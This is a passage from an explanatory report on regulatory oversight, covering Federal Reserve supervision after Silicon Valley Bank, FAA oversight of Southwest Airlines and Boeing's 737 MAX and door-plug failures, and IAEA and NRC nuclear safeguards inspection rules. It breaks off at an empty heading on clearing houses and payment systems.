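In November 2025 the Fed told its examiners, in a new set of principles, to concentrate on material financial risks and rely more on the work of other regulators and a bank's own internal auditors. The Fed also planned to cut its Washington supervision staff by about 30% by the end of 2026. Most examiners work for the regional Reserve Banks, so the cut would fall mainly on the people who set policy and compare one team's judgments with another's.

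The OCC and the FDIC made a similar change by rule, which they proposed in October 2025 and adopted in final form in August 2026. The draft limited MRAs to practices that could materially harm a bank's finances and to actual violations of law. The agencies argued that banks should know the standard they have to meet, and that examiners who make fewer demands can insist on the important ones. The Silicon Valley Bank team, which had 31 open findings, is a good example of the problem they describe.

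Barr, who stayed on as a governor, opposed the Fed's changes. He argued that weak management usually shows up before financial losses do, and that supervisors who wait for the losses will act too late. The case of Silicon Valley Bank also supports his argument. The bank reported healthy profits and adequate capital through 2021, although its managers were already failing to control its risks. In the London Whale case, too, a demand that seemed to be only about documentation turned out to concern a dangerous portfolio.

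Both readings are partly right, because Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors were slow to identify the main financial risk and slow to enforce their findings about the bank's management. Narrowing the findings addresses the first fault. It helps with the second only if examiners use the time they save to press for corrections, and neither agency has committed to faster enforcement.

In November 2025 the Fed also changed its rating rule for large companies, which it grades on capital, liquidity and governance. Previously, a company with a deficient grade on any of the three lost its "well managed" status, which it needs for some acquisitions and new activities. Under the new rule, a company can keep that status with one deficient grade, as long as it is not the lowest possible grade. Barr voted against the change. Silicon Valley Bank's parent would have remained "well managed" under the new rule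 in August 2022, when its only deficient grade was for governance and was not the lowest.

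## Airlines and Boeing, 1996 to 2026

The worst failures of aviation supervision have come from reducing oversight too soon, whereas the Federal Reserve increased its supervision of Silicon Valley Bank too late. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) examines new airlines closely, but once it trusts a company, it relies more on the company's own checks and reports. It also authorises employees of aircraft manufacturers to make findings on its behalf, a practice called delegation.

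### How a new airline gets its certificate

An airline needs an FAA certificate before it can carry passengers. The FAA's *Introduction to Certification* describes five phases and three "gates", checkpoints the company must pass between phases. The first four phase names in the table come from the FAA's *14 CFR Part 121 Air Carrier Certification*. The fifth comes from the FAA's *Guidance During the Certification Process*, which is for repair stations and uses the same names for the first four.

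| Phase | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1. Preapplication | The company contacts the FAA, learns the rules and prepares its documents |
| 2. Formal application | The company submits its application letter and supporting documents |
| 3. Design assessment | The FAA checks whether the airline's planned procedures meet the rules |
| 4. Performance assessment | The FAA checks whether the procedures work in practice |
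| 5. Administrative functions | The FAA issues the certificate and files a report |

The first phase is mostly liaison. According to the FAA's *Completing the Pre-Application Checklist*, the founders write to a local FAA office or meet its staff, who direct them to the regulations, sample letters and forms they will need. In guidance archived in 2012, the FAA called this phase the most demanding and time-consuming part of the process. It also told applicants to use the time to learn about safety management systems, which are companies' own programmes for finding and reducing risks before they cause an accident.

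According to the FAA's *Completing the Certification Process*, the formal application begins the actual certification process. An FAA project team then follows the company through the remaining phases. Design and performance need separate checks because a good manual does not prove that anyone follows it. For example, inspectors might first read an airline's plan for tracking repairs and later watch whether its mechanics use it.

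At the end of certification, FAA staff write a report on the process. Under the older guidance, the report had to include the results of the airline's test operations and a summary of the main difficulties in each phase. The local office keeps the report for as long as the airline is active, so inspectors who arrive years later can see where the airline struggled at the start.

The NRC's phases for a nuclear plant continue into operation, but an airline completes all of the FAA's phases before it carries its first passenger. After that, the FAA periodically reviews the airline and continually checks whether its approved programmes work.

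### Principal inspectors and the ValuJet crash

The FAA assigns principal inspectors to each certified airline, one for maintenance and others for areas such as flight operations. Their assignments are long-term, but they work from an FAA office. In 2007, for example, the office that oversaw Dallas-based Southwest Airlines was in nearby Irving.

These inspectors have more direct power than a resident inspector at a nuclear plant, who cannot shut down a reactor. If an FAA inspector learns that an airline is about to fly an unsafe plane, the inspector must ground it. According to FAA guidance, Congress gave this duty to the individual inspector rather than the head of the agency, and an inspector who is still in doubt after thinking it over should ground the plane.

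In May 1996 a jet flown by ValuJet, a low-fare airline, crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. The FAA responded by watching new airlines more closely. ValuJet had grown quickly in less than three years of flying, and a certificate shows only that an airline met the rules at the size it was when the FAA examined it. Silicon Valley Bank's rapid growth later caused its supervisors the same difficulty.

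The FAA also began to use data to decide where inspectors should look. Under its Air Transportation Oversight System, inspectors were supposed to identify the main risks at each airline and check the systems the airline used to control them. Like risk-focused bank examination, this approach makes sense because inspectors cannot check everything.

The results were disappointing. In 2002 the Department of Transportation's inspector general, who audits the FAA, found that its offices used inconsistent methods and that inspectors were confused about how to assess risk. In 2005 the inspector general found that inspectors had missed 26% of their planned inspections, and that more than half of those were in areas the FAA had already identified as risky. The FAA has since replaced the system with the Safety Assurance System, which it also uses during certification.

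In the 1990s the FAA and the airlines also started partnership programmes to share safety information. If an airline reports its own violation through the voluntary disclosure programme, the FAA closes the case with a letter instead of a fine. The violation must not have been deliberate, and the airline must have stopped it immediately and must correct the underlying cause. The FAA argues that the programme reveals problems it would otherwise miss. That is plausible, but the programme works only if someone checks that the airline has met the conditions. According to the Center for Public Integrity, the inspector general told Congress that such programmes relied on "the integrity of the people using them".

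### Southwest Airlines, 2007 and 2008

In 1988 an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 lost a large part of its fuselage at 24,000 feet, and one person died. The FAA later ordered airlines to check the fuselages of older 737s for cracks every 4,500 flights once a plane had flown 35,000 times. An airline that discovers it has missed a check must ground the plane at once.

Southwest discovered on 14 March 2007 that it had missed these checks, and told the FAA's principal maintenance inspector the next day. He did not ground the planes, and encouraged the airline to use the voluntary disclosure programme, which would spare it a fine. On 19 March Southwest formally reported the violation and said it had inspected or grounded every affected plane. But it kept flying some of them until 23 March, and its officials later said the inspector had given them permission.

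The inspector general described these events to a House committee in Scovel (2008), *Actions Needed To Strengthen FAA's Safety Oversight and Use of Partnership Programs*. He estimated that 46 planes had carried 6 million passengers over up to nine months without the required checks. When Southwest inspected the planes, it found cracks in five.

On 22 March, while some of the planes were still flying, another FAA inspector saw a mechanic at Chicago's Midway airport repairing a crack in a plane that Southwest should have grounded. He asked the colleague responsible for that fleet, who told him the principal inspector had let the airline keep flying. The FAA did not obtain a list of the planes by registration number until November, so for eight months it could not have known whether the airline had dealt with all of them.

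To fix the problem, Southwest proposed hiring one more person and reminding its staff to read the safety orders carefully. The principal inspector accepted this and closed the case, and he needed his manager's approval for neither step. The reminder was not enough. Scovel showed that Southwest violated four such orders eight times between December 2006 and March 2008.

The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Review of FAA’s Safety Oversight of Airlines* (2008) concluded that the FAA office had an "overly collaborative" relationship with Southwest. The Southwest manager who dealt with the FAA had previously been an FAA inspector assigned to the airline, and he switched employers in two weeks. At Southwest he ran compliance with safety orders and voluntary disclosures, so he sent reports to the principal inspector who had been his boss at the FAA.

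The principal inspector gave a different explanation during an internal review. He admitted that he should have grounded the planes, but said he had wanted to avoid a negative effect on the FAA. Grounding them would have drawn attention to violations that his office had missed. An inspector can become lenient to protect his own agency's reputation as well as the company's.

The FAA had also encouraged him to see the airline as a client. In 2003 it had started a customer service initiative that defined its customers as the people and companies that asked it for certificates and other services. The inspector general thought the initiative had unintentionally harmed oversight, and recommended that the FAA state in writing that inspectors work for the flying public.

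### Was it one bad office?

James Oberstar, who chaired the House committee, called the affair a "systematic breakdown" and denied that one rogue individual was to blame, PBS reported. Much of the evidence supports him. One of the two inspectors who exposed the violations had first raised concerns about Southwest's compliance in 2003, and nobody at the FAA had reviewed the airline's system for following safety orders since 1999. When the case became public, 21 important inspections were at least five years overdue.

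The FAA's own investigators found in April 2007 that the principal inspector had let the planes fly, but the agency took no enforcement action against Southwest until November. Meanwhile, the FAA removed one of the whistleblowers from oversight for five months after an anonymous complaint that it never substantiated, but only transferred the principal inspector to another office. FAA managers had similarly given an inspector at Northwest Airlines office duties after he raised safety concerns and the airline complained about him.

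The inspector general spent about two months on the review and looked closely at only one airline's office, so he could not say how common such relationships were. But he pointed out that the same weak controls existed throughout the agency, so the FAA could not be sure the problem was confined to Southwest.

The inspector general made eight recommendations. The FAA accepted six in full, including a second signature on voluntary disclosures and a two-year ban on former inspectors representing an airline they had overseen. It refused to rotate supervisory inspectors, arguing that regular moves would be hard on families and too expensive. The FAA estimated that moving all flight inspectors every three years would cost $129 million a year, while moving only the principal inspectors, which was close to what the inspector general had asked for, would cost $12 million. That does not seem excessive,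 given that the FAA proposed to fine Southwest $10.2 million for this one case.

The FAA later found similar problems in its oversight of Southwest. AVweb's *FAA Admits Lax Oversight Of Southwest Airlines* describes an internal FAA report, covering 2018 to 2020, that upheld many of the whistleblowers' claims about that oversight. The 2008 reforms had dealt with former inspectors and with a single inspector's signature. According to AVweb, the later report found close ties at a much higher level, including a personal relationship between Southwest's chief executive and a former acting head of the FAA.

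### How delegation works at Boeing

Aircraft manufacturers need two main kinds of certificate. A type certificate approves a plane's design. An airworthiness certificate, which the FAA issues at the end of production, confirms that an individual plane is safe to fly. The FAA can delegate work on both.

The FAA has delegated some of its checks on aircraft to manufacturers' engineers for more than half a century. These engineers know their company's products better than any government employee could, and the FAA does not have enough staff to check every part of every plane. Regulators in other countries delegate for the same reasons.

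In 2005 the FAA created the current programme, Organization Designation Authorization, and finished putting it in place in 2009. Under it, the FAA authorises a company to set up a unit of employees who act for the government. When the 737 MAX was in development, these employees were called "authorised representatives". Boeing had to show that each part of the design met the rules, and a representative checked the evidence through inspections and tests. The FAA reviewed some of that work, chosen according to risk, before it issued the type certificate, and it remained responsible for the result.

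A Boeing employee who represented the FAA could be judging the work of a colleague in the next office. The inspector general warned in a review for 2012 that the new programme had greatly reduced the FAA's role in approving such representatives, and that some FAA offices were not dealing properly with those who performed badly.

The FAA had a special office to oversee Boeing's unit, but in 2015 the inspector general found that the agency had no comprehensive method for determining how many people the work required. Union officials said there were already too few inspectors and engineers to watch the existing representatives. The inspector general also found that FAA staff mostly caught minor problems, such as paperwork errors, and often missed matters that could affect critical systems. An understaffed office will tend to find minor problems because checking a form takes less time and expertise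 than checking a design.

### The 737 MAX

Boeing developed the 737 MAX as a new version of an aircraft the FAA had first certified in 1967. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilots. The software used readings from only one of the plane's two sensors that measured the angle between the wings and the oncoming air.

The FAA certified the first MAX in March 2017. In October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered the software on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the plane crashed. The same thing happened on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The crashes killed all 346 people on board.

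The most detailed public account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's investigators worked for 18 months, received about 600,000 pages of records and held two dozen official interviews. They blamed Boeing's engineering assumptions and secrecy, and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA, which they attributed to regulatory capture.

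The FAA had meant to delegate only familiar or low-risk work and to keep anything new or critical to safety. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks on the MAX, about a third. By November 2016, four months before it issued the certificate, it had delegated 79 of 91, or 87%.

These numbers do not prove that delegation caused the crashes. In 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft, so Boeing's share was not unusual. Which tasks the FAA delegated, and how much Boeing's representatives told the agency, probably mattered more than the share of work delegated.

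The committee found several cases in which representatives raised a safety concern inside Boeing but did not tell the FAA, because no rule required them to. In Boeing's own November 2016 survey, 39% of the representatives reported "undue pressure". This is strong evidence, since Boeing had no reason to make its representatives look less independent than they were. It also shows that a delegate faces a harder version of the problem than examiners inside a bank do, because the company decides the delegate's pay and promotion.

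Some of the blame lay with the FAA's senior managers. At least twice, they overruled the agency's own specialists in ways that helped Boeing, once over the rudder cables on the MAX and once over lightning protection on the 787. Taking work back from Boeing's representatives would not have helped in either case, because the FAA's specialists had done their job.

FAA employees shared some of these worries. In a contractor's survey, still in draft in February 2020, 54% of staff in the aircraft certification service thought the FAA did not delegate appropriately, and 56% thought outside influence on the agency was affecting safety.

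The committee also had evidence that the FAA had known about conflicts of interest before it certified the MAX. By 2015 the agency had 13 open investigations into Boeing, some of them into tools left inside planes and subcontractors who falsified records. The FAA settled them for $12 million, with up to $24 million more if Boeing broke the agreement. Boeing also promised that the two most senior people in its delegated unit would not advocate for the company, which suggests they had been. The Washington Post reported in 2019 that Boeing had not kept all its promises and that the FAA had not collected the additional money.

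The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and Republican members called it "partisan", as Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* noted. The report also examined only Boeing's delegated unit, so it could not compare Boeing with manufacturers whose planes had not crashed. But its main figures on delegation came from the inspector general and its survey of representatives from Boeing, so a reader can accept both without accepting the committee's politics.

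The FAA's best defence was its safety record. From 2010 to 2018, while the FAA delegated extensively, American airlines carried billions of passengers and had one passenger death. The House committee answered that this success had made both Boeing and the FAA complacent. Boeing and the FAA also maintained that the certification followed the regulations. If they were right, the plane would have passed even a perfect audit. An auditor who only compares a design with the rules will not find a danger that the rules do not cover, and such gaps are most likely with new technology.

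### What changed after the crashes

The FAA grounded the MAX and, from 2019, issued the airworthiness certificate for every new MAX itself, a power it had delegated to Boeing. It said its staff would review each plane individually and in person. In 2022 it also stopped Boeing from issuing certificates for the 787 because of production quality problems. Boeing kept the rest of its delegated authority.

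In 2020 Congress passed a law to strengthen the FAA's oversight of manufacturers that carried out inspections on the agency's behalf. Both the law and the FAA's own restrictions were in force when the next serious failure occurred.

### The door plug

On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 at 16,000 feet. Workers had not installed the four bolts that hold it in place.

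The FAA had taken back the job of issuing the certificate for every new MAX and was still doing it, so one of its own inspectors had presumably approved this plane. Someone examining the finished aircraft would have had little chance of seeing bolts behind a cabin wall. The FAA also needed to know what workers were doing several stages earlier in production.

The FAA then sent inspectors to the factories for a six-week special audit to look for gaps in quality control that might explain the accident. According to Fortune (2024), FAA head Mike Whitaker told a House subcommittee in February that about two dozen inspectors were at Boeing's 737 plant in Renton, Washington, and perhaps six were in Wichita, Kansas, where a supplier built the fuselages. The FAA later sought $3.1 million in fines for violations it said Boeing had committed between September 2023 and February 2024, Fortune (2025)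 reported. That period covers the accident and most of the audit.

A fine of that size means little to Boeing. The House committee had dismissed the much larger 2015 settlement as insignificant beside the company's profits. But the FAA also limited production of the MAX to 38 planes a month, a step it had never taken. Boeing needed to build more planes to pay down its debts, so the cap gave it a strong reason to satisfy the inspectors. The cap also removed some of the pressure to hurry, which the House investigators had named as a cause of Boeing's earlier mistakes.

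### "Too focused on paperwork audits"

Whitaker told a Senate committee on 13 June 2024 that before the accident the FAA had kept too much distance from Boeing, and that its approach had been "too focused on paperwork audits" at the expense of inspections. According to Roll Call (2024), he agreed with senators that the agency had been too lenient while Boeing's quality declined. FlightGlobal reported that he called the changes since the accident permanent, and that the FAA had several open investigations of Boeing, some based on whistleblower tips.

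The inspector general had made nearly the same criticism in 2015, so for almost nine years the FAA had evidence that its staff were concentrating on documents. The agency's head could easily criticise these habits in front of angry senators because he had mostly inherited them. The FAA had no such reason to agree with the inspector general in 2015.

FLYING's *FAA Head Vows Increase in Boeing Oversight* reports that Whitaker thought the missing bolts showed the weakness of that approach. An auditor who reads production records can find an unsigned form but learns little about unrecorded work. Audits of records are useful when a factory runs steadily and its paperwork is reliable, because a small team can then review a lot of work. A factory in trouble is likely to have unreliable records, and the auditors may be the last to notice its problems.

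The FAA had moved towards auditing Boeing's paperwork either without first confirming that production was stable or without noticing when it became unstable. Boeing looked ready for such audits because it had been building the 737 for half a century and most of its engineers and managers knew the rules well, but that experience was not evidence that its current operations were stable. It was making a new version of the plane at a rapid pace, and the FAA's investigations before 2015 had already found recurring production faults.

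The FAA had to rebuild the earlier stages. It began meeting Boeing weekly to follow the company's progress, Skift (2024) reported, and put more inspectors where they could watch the work. It also kept auditing. Eno Center for Transportation's *Senate Committee Reviews Boeing’s (and others) Manufacturing Shortfalls* describes Whitaker's long-term aim as combining data, inspections and audits to spot problems before they caused an accident. Congress had recently passed another law, the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024, which required the agency to inspect manufacturers according to risk and gave whistleblowers more protection.

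The FAA could reverse course because it had kept its legal powers. It could send inspectors into Boeing's factories, withhold certificates and limit production without the company's permission. It was harder to make up for what the agency had not learned in the years when it mostly read documents, and the first large group of inspectors had to learn about the production line while also investigating an accident.

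### Easing the restrictions, 2025 and 2026

The FAA has since relaxed most of the restrictions in steps:

| Date | What the FAA did |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | Renewed Boeing's general authorisation to act for it, for three years from 1 June |
| September 2025 | Let Boeing certify some finished 737 MAX and 787 planes, in alternate weeks |
| October 2025 | Allowed Boeing to build 42 MAX planes a month |
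| May 2026 | Approved an increase to 47 a month |
| July 2026 | Let Boeing certify all finished 737 MAX and 787 planes again |

Reports disagree about whether the FAA lifted its cap on 737 Max production in October 2025. AviationPros' *FAA Approves Boeing's Next Max Production Increase, CEO Ortberg Says* says it did, while The Spokesman-Review's *Boeing wins FAA approval to ramp up 737 Max production* says production was still capped at 42 in May 2026. Either way, Boeing did not raise production to 47 until the FAA had examined its plans.

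Boeing tested its production system at the higher rate before that final examination, known as a capstone review. FAA inspectors then carried out what a spokesperson called extensive reviews of the production lines. Boeing's chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, said the company would wait about six months between increases of five planes a month. He also acknowledged that the Renton factory could not reach 57 a month under the current safety and quality processes, so Boeing was opening another line in Everett, Washington. Boeing had previously hoped to reach that rate at Renton, which is a sign that the new processes constrain the company.

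A gradual increase gives the regulator a chance to stop after each step. Silicon Valley Bank, by contrast, had tripled in size before its new supervisors gave it their first ratings. But the FAA may be leaving more of the decision to Boeing over time. In July 2026 the head of Boeing's commercial aircraft business said the company was using its own safety management system and risk assessment to judge when it was ready for the next increase, to 52 (Khaleej Times, *Boeing focused on production, not new orders at Farnborough Airshow*, 2026). She did not say what part the FAA would play.

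By September, Boeing was taking longer than planned to reach steady 737 MAX production of 47 a month because it could not make wings fast enough, according to Airways' *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX*. In October, it was aiming for 52 a month in 2027, according to CAPA's *Boeing targeting ramp up to 52 737 MAXs per month in 2027*.

### The alternating weeks

The FAA was cautious in returning to Boeing the power to issue airworthiness certificates. From 29 September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued them in alternating weeks. The FAA (2025) said this would free its inspectors to watch critical stages of assembly, look for trends, and check that mechanics followed the approved design. The inspectors would also check whether Boeing's employees could report safety problems without fear of punishment.

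After eight months, the FAA found that production quality looked much the same whether it or Boeing had issued the certificates. The FAA (2026) gave this as its reason for letting Boeing issue all the certificates again from 20 July. *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications* (Walsh, 2026) reports that the agency will continue to inspect and audit the production lines.

This was a better test than regulators usually make before they reduce their oversight. The two sets of inspectors examined similar planes from the same factories in the same months, so a difference in their findings would have suggested that one side was more lenient. Economists had made a similar comparison using the alternating state and federal examinations of American banks.

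The test had limits. Boeing's staff knew that the FAA was comparing them with its own inspectors, and they may become less strict now that the comparison has ended. The FAA said the findings were comparable but did not publish the figures, so outsiders cannot tell how large a difference the test would have detected. The test also covered only the last stage of production, so it could not show whether Boeing's representatives are independent enough to judge a new design, which was the problem with the MAX, or whether they or the FAA's inspectors would notice missing bolts inside a finished plane.

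The case for letting Boeing sign the certificates again depends on how the FAA uses the time it saves. If its inspectors spend that time on the factory floor, they will be better placed to catch a fault like the missing bolts than they were when signing certificates at the end of the line. But if the agency later cuts the number of inspectors because Boeing's results look good, it will again be relying mainly on Boeing's account of its own work. The FAA will have to decide whether to renew Boeing's general authorisation when it expires at the end of May 2028.

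## Firms that hold nuclear material, payment systems or defence secrets

Governments base their oversight of firms that hold nuclear material, payment systems or defence secrets largely on what the firms hold, however mature their operations are. A company that stores plutonium cannot easily earn lighter oversight by operating well, because theft of the plutonium would be as dangerous after twenty good years as on the first day. Boeing, by contrast, regained its powers by showing the FAA that it could build planes properly.

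Inspectors may arrive earlier at firms that hold nuclear material, payment systems or defence secrets than at other firms, sometimes before there is anything to guard, and they may come without notice. The people involved may need security clearances, and the state may have the power to take control.

### How much material makes a bomb

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental organisation, inspects civilian nuclear plants to check that countries are not secretly using the plants' nuclear material for weapons. It calls this work safeguards. Its agreement is with a government, and the main worry is that the government itself will take the material, perhaps with the operator's help. IAEA inspectors are therefore international officials, not embedded supervisors, even at a plant they watch all year.

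Most safeguards agreements follow a model text, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually called INFCIRC/153. It applies to countries that have promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to acquire nuclear weapons. The IAEA draws conclusions only about selected facilities in the United States and the treaty's four other nuclear-weapon states, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

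Under the model text, inspectors aim to detect the loss of a "significant quantity" of material in time. In its 2022 glossary, the IAEA defines this as roughly the amount at which nobody can rule out that a country could make a bomb. The glossary also estimates how long a country would need to turn each material into metal parts for a weapon:

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
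|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days |
| Plutonium oxide and other pure compounds | 8 kg | 1–3 weeks |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

Uranium-235 is the kind of uranium that can sustain a chain reaction, and enrichment raises its share. Highly enriched uranium is at least 20% uranium-235. The quantities allow for material lost during manufacture. The times are deliberately cautious, as they assume that the country has already built and tested everything else it needs.

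Timeliness goals set how often inspectors must check, so that they discover a loss before the material can be made into a weapon. In a booklet from the 1980s, the IAEA set these goals at up to four weeks for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that had not been in a reactor, and twelve months for low-enriched uranium. Four weeks is longer than the glossary's estimate for converting plutonium oxide, so an inspector could arrive on schedule and still be too late. The IAEA acknowledged in the booklet that the goals also reflected the resources available. It now plans its inspections country by country.

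### The limits on inspection

INFCIRC/153 also limits how much routine inspection a country has to accept, because its drafters wanted to avoid disrupting plants or exposing commercial secrets. The limit depends on the amount of material, measured in "effective kilograms", a unit that gives more weight to material closer to weapons use. A kilogram of plutonium counts as one effective kilogram. For uranium enriched to 1% or more, inspectors multiply the weight by the square of the enrichment, so a kilogram at 90% counts as 0.81 and a kilogram at 3% as 0.0009.

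In the table, E is the larger of the plant's stock and its yearly throughput, both measured in effective kilograms. A person-day is a day on which one inspector has access for up to eight hours.

| Facility | Maximum routine inspection per year |
|---|---|
| Any facility with up to 5 effective kilograms | One inspection |
| Larger reactor or sealed store | 50 person-days |
| Other plant with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5% | 30 × √E person-days, or 450 if that is more |
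| Any other plant | 100 + 0.4 × E person-days |

Japan's Rokkasho plant, for example, separates plutonium from spent fuel. Its owner expects it to produce 3.2 tonnes of plutonium a year by fiscal 2030, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New provisional operation plan for Rokkasho* (2026). Counting only that plutonium, E is 3,200 and its square root is about 56.6, so the limit is about 1,700 person-days. If the plant's stock is larger than a year's output, the limit is higher. Keeping one inspector on duty day and night takes 1,095 person-days, which leaves about 600 for other work.

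For a factory that makes reactor fuel from 500 tonnes of uranium a year, enriched to 3%, E is 500,000 × 0.03², or 450, and the inspection limit is 280 person-days. The factory handles more than 150 times the weight of Rokkasho's plutonium but can receive only a sixth as much inspection.

The minimum matters most for small plants. A workshop with 9 kg of plutonium, just over one significant quantity, would have a limit of 90 person-days under the square-root formula. The minimum raises that to 450, well above the limit for the large uranium factory. The minimum applies whenever E is below 225.

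This minimum stops the limit from falling below 450 days of inspection, but it does not guarantee that many. The IAEA must do no more routine inspection than the job requires, and it agrees on an expected figure with each country. In 1982 those figures added up to about a quarter of the total allowed, according to the IAEA booklet. A typical factory for low-enriched fuel received 70 to 80 person-days, while one that handled highly enriched uranium, or a mixture of uranium and plutonium, might need up to 600. These totals are only roughly comparable, because even an inspector's brief visit to change the film in a camera counted as a person-day.

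Maturity still has some influence below the limit. When the IAEA plans inspections, it considers how well a country tracks its own material and whether the people who keep the accounts are independent of the plant's operator. Good records can therefore reduce the number of inspections, but they do not reduce the weight given to the plutonium itself.

The limit on inspection rises with the square root of the amount of plutonium, so four times as much plutonium only doubles it. That is reasonable if one inspector can watch a large flow as easily as a small one, but measurement errors grow with the flow. If Rokkasho's measurements were wrong by 1%, the discrepancy would be 32 kg a year, or four significant quantities. Sending more inspectors would not solve that problem, so the IAEA also uses seals, cameras and its own measurements.

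### Before the plant opens

A country that decides to build a nuclear plant must immediately send the IAEA preliminary information about it, and more detail as the design progresses. Inspectors then visit to check the design before any nuclear material arrives. At a plant like Rokkasho, inspectors who had not checked the pipes by then would have to rely on the drawings, because much of the material will later flow out of sight behind thick concrete walls.

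The IAEA and Japan have jointly run a laboratory at the Rokkasho reprocessing plant since 2005, according to Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority. The plant has so far operated only in test runs, and its owner plans to start operations in the second half of fiscal 2027. The laboratory will have been there for more than twenty years by then, partly because the plant has been delayed.

Once running, such a plant operates day and night for long periods. In the 1980s the IAEA thought inspectors had to be there continuously, or at least be available around the clock. Today its glossary describes "continuous inspection" as keeping unbroken knowledge of the material, which may not require anyone in the building. Instruments can do some of the monitoring. In *Statement by Minister SHIMIZU Chitaru at the IAEA Board of Governors Meeting*, Shimizu (2026) mentioned both unattended measurement and the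 Rokkasho laboratory as part of Japan's safeguards.

### Surprise visits and the country's consent

The IAEA normally gives at least 24 hours' notice of a routine inspection at a plant with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and a week's notice at most others. It may also make some routine inspections without notice, on randomly chosen dates. But when practicable, it should tell the country roughly when to expect them, which makes them less of a surprise.

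At some fuel factories, the operator regularly enters data about its work in a secure electronic mailbox, and IAEA inspectors arrive at short notice on random dates to check it. The operator therefore has to commit to its figures before it knows whether anyone will verify them. Inspectors may also visit two plants at almost the same time, so that one cannot lend material to the other and have the IAEA count it twice.

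The model text lets the country decide which inspectors to accept, instead of requiring security clearances. The IAEA must give the country each candidate's name, nationality and qualifications, and the country has 30 days to answer. It can also object later to an inspector it has already accepted. If repeated refusals get in the way of inspections, the IAEA's Board of Governors can consider what to do. The country may also send an escort, as long as the escort does not delay the inspector. American nuclear companies have no such rights over the NRC's inspectors.

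IAEA inspectors may not operate a plant or give orders to its staff, and the IAEA has no power to take the plant over. If the IAEA's board decides that an action is essential and urgent, it can call on the country to take it without delay. If the IAEA cannot verify that all the nuclear material is still in peaceful use, the board can report the country to the United Nations Security Council and cut off IAEA assistance.

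These limits matter most when the IAEA suspects something. Its closest equivalent to an ad hoc audit is the "special inspection". The agency uses the term "ad hoc inspection" for checks on a country's first declaration and on material entering or leaving the country. For a special inspection, the IAEA must consult the country and get its agreement to any extra access. In 1993 North Korea refused a special inspection of two sites. The IAEA's board reported the refusal to the Security Council, but the inspectors still did not get in.

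Inspections based on declared material also miss whatever a country hides. After the IAEA learned of undeclared nuclear work in several countries with safeguards agreements, it drew up an additional agreement in 1997 that gives inspectors access to more places. Inspectors normally give 24 hours' notice, but two hours can be enough if they are already there for another inspection.

The IAEA acknowledged in its booklet that it could not judge safeguards by the share of diversions they detected, because effective safeguards discourage countries from trying. This makes it hard to say whether 1,700 person-days at Rokkasho would be too many or too few. A country can at least use the formula to work out the limit before it builds the plant.

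### American plants with weapons-usable uranium

In the United States, BWX Technologies makes fuel for the navy's reactors at plants in Lynchburg, Virginia, and Erwin, Tennessee. Both plants use highly enriched uranium and have resident inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). According to the NRC's *Resident Inspector Program*, only "certain fuel cycle facilities" have resident inspectors. Factories that make fuel from low-enriched uranium generally have visiting inspectors, even though they may handle far more uranium.

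The residents' work is part of the NRC's core inspection programme for fuel plants. The agency can add inspections after an event or at a plant with particular problems, and it reviews each company's performance. Fuel plants therefore have every stage from monitoring to ad hoc audit, as power reactors do.

The NRC may send resident inspectors before a site has any nuclear material to protect. It stationed some at a South Carolina plant that the government was building to turn plutonium from weapons into reactor fuel. The government cancelled the project before the plant could open. Plutonium may not have been the only reason for sending residents so early, since the NRC also sends them to reactors under construction.

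Residents at fuel plants do not need to announce themselves, because the NRC's 1979 access rule covers these plants as well as reactors. Security clearances are a bigger difference. Workers with access to the highly enriched uranium need a clearance, and so do inspectors who see classified details of the navy's fuel. The requirement protects secrets, but it also leaves fewer people who can do the inspector's job or check it from outside. Many of those who qualify have probably worked in the same small industry, which could increase the risk of capture through shared outlook.

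The state also has unusually strong powers to step in. Under the Atomic Energy Act, the NRC can take back nuclear material from a company after revoking its licence. In cases of extreme importance to national defence or public safety, the agency can recover the material, or enter and operate the facility, before it holds the usual hearings. Recovering the material would be more practical than operating the facility, because most of the people who know how to run it work for the company.

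### The board that can only recommend

Contractors make and maintain American nuclear weapons at sites that belong to the Department of Energy, and the NRC does not license most of these sites. In 1988 Congress created a separate agency, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, to advise the department on safety there. The board sends recommendations to the Secretary of Energy, who must publicly accept or reject them, but it cannot fine a contractor or order anyone to stop work.

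The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) has resident inspectors at some of the sites. DNFSB's *Resident Inspectors* describes how they gather information, take part in coordinated safety reviews and brief the board on the results. They often resolve problems by giving site staff informal advice, and they also pass on good practices and suggestions for improvement. Their job combines liaison and monitoring, but they cannot issue violations. The board did not say how often the advice fails, so the description does not show how effective residents are without the power to punish.

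The board's weakness makes more sense because the state already owns the sites. The Department of Energy can stop the work or replace the contractor without taking over a private company. But it is also responsible for getting the weapons built, so it has a reason to tolerate delays in fixing safety problems. The board gives the department an outside opinion and makes it harder to ignore that opinion quietly.

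The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board advises the Department of Energy but has no enforcement power, so it depends heavily on access. In 2018 the department issued an order restricting what the board could see, and the next year Congress changed the law to require "prompt and unfettered" access. The board also reviews the designs of new facilities, so its involvement can begin before construction. Its resident inspectors need clearances because so much of the work is classified. They can look around without arranging a formal visit, which helps make up for the board's inability to enforce its advice.

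### Clearing houses and payment systems

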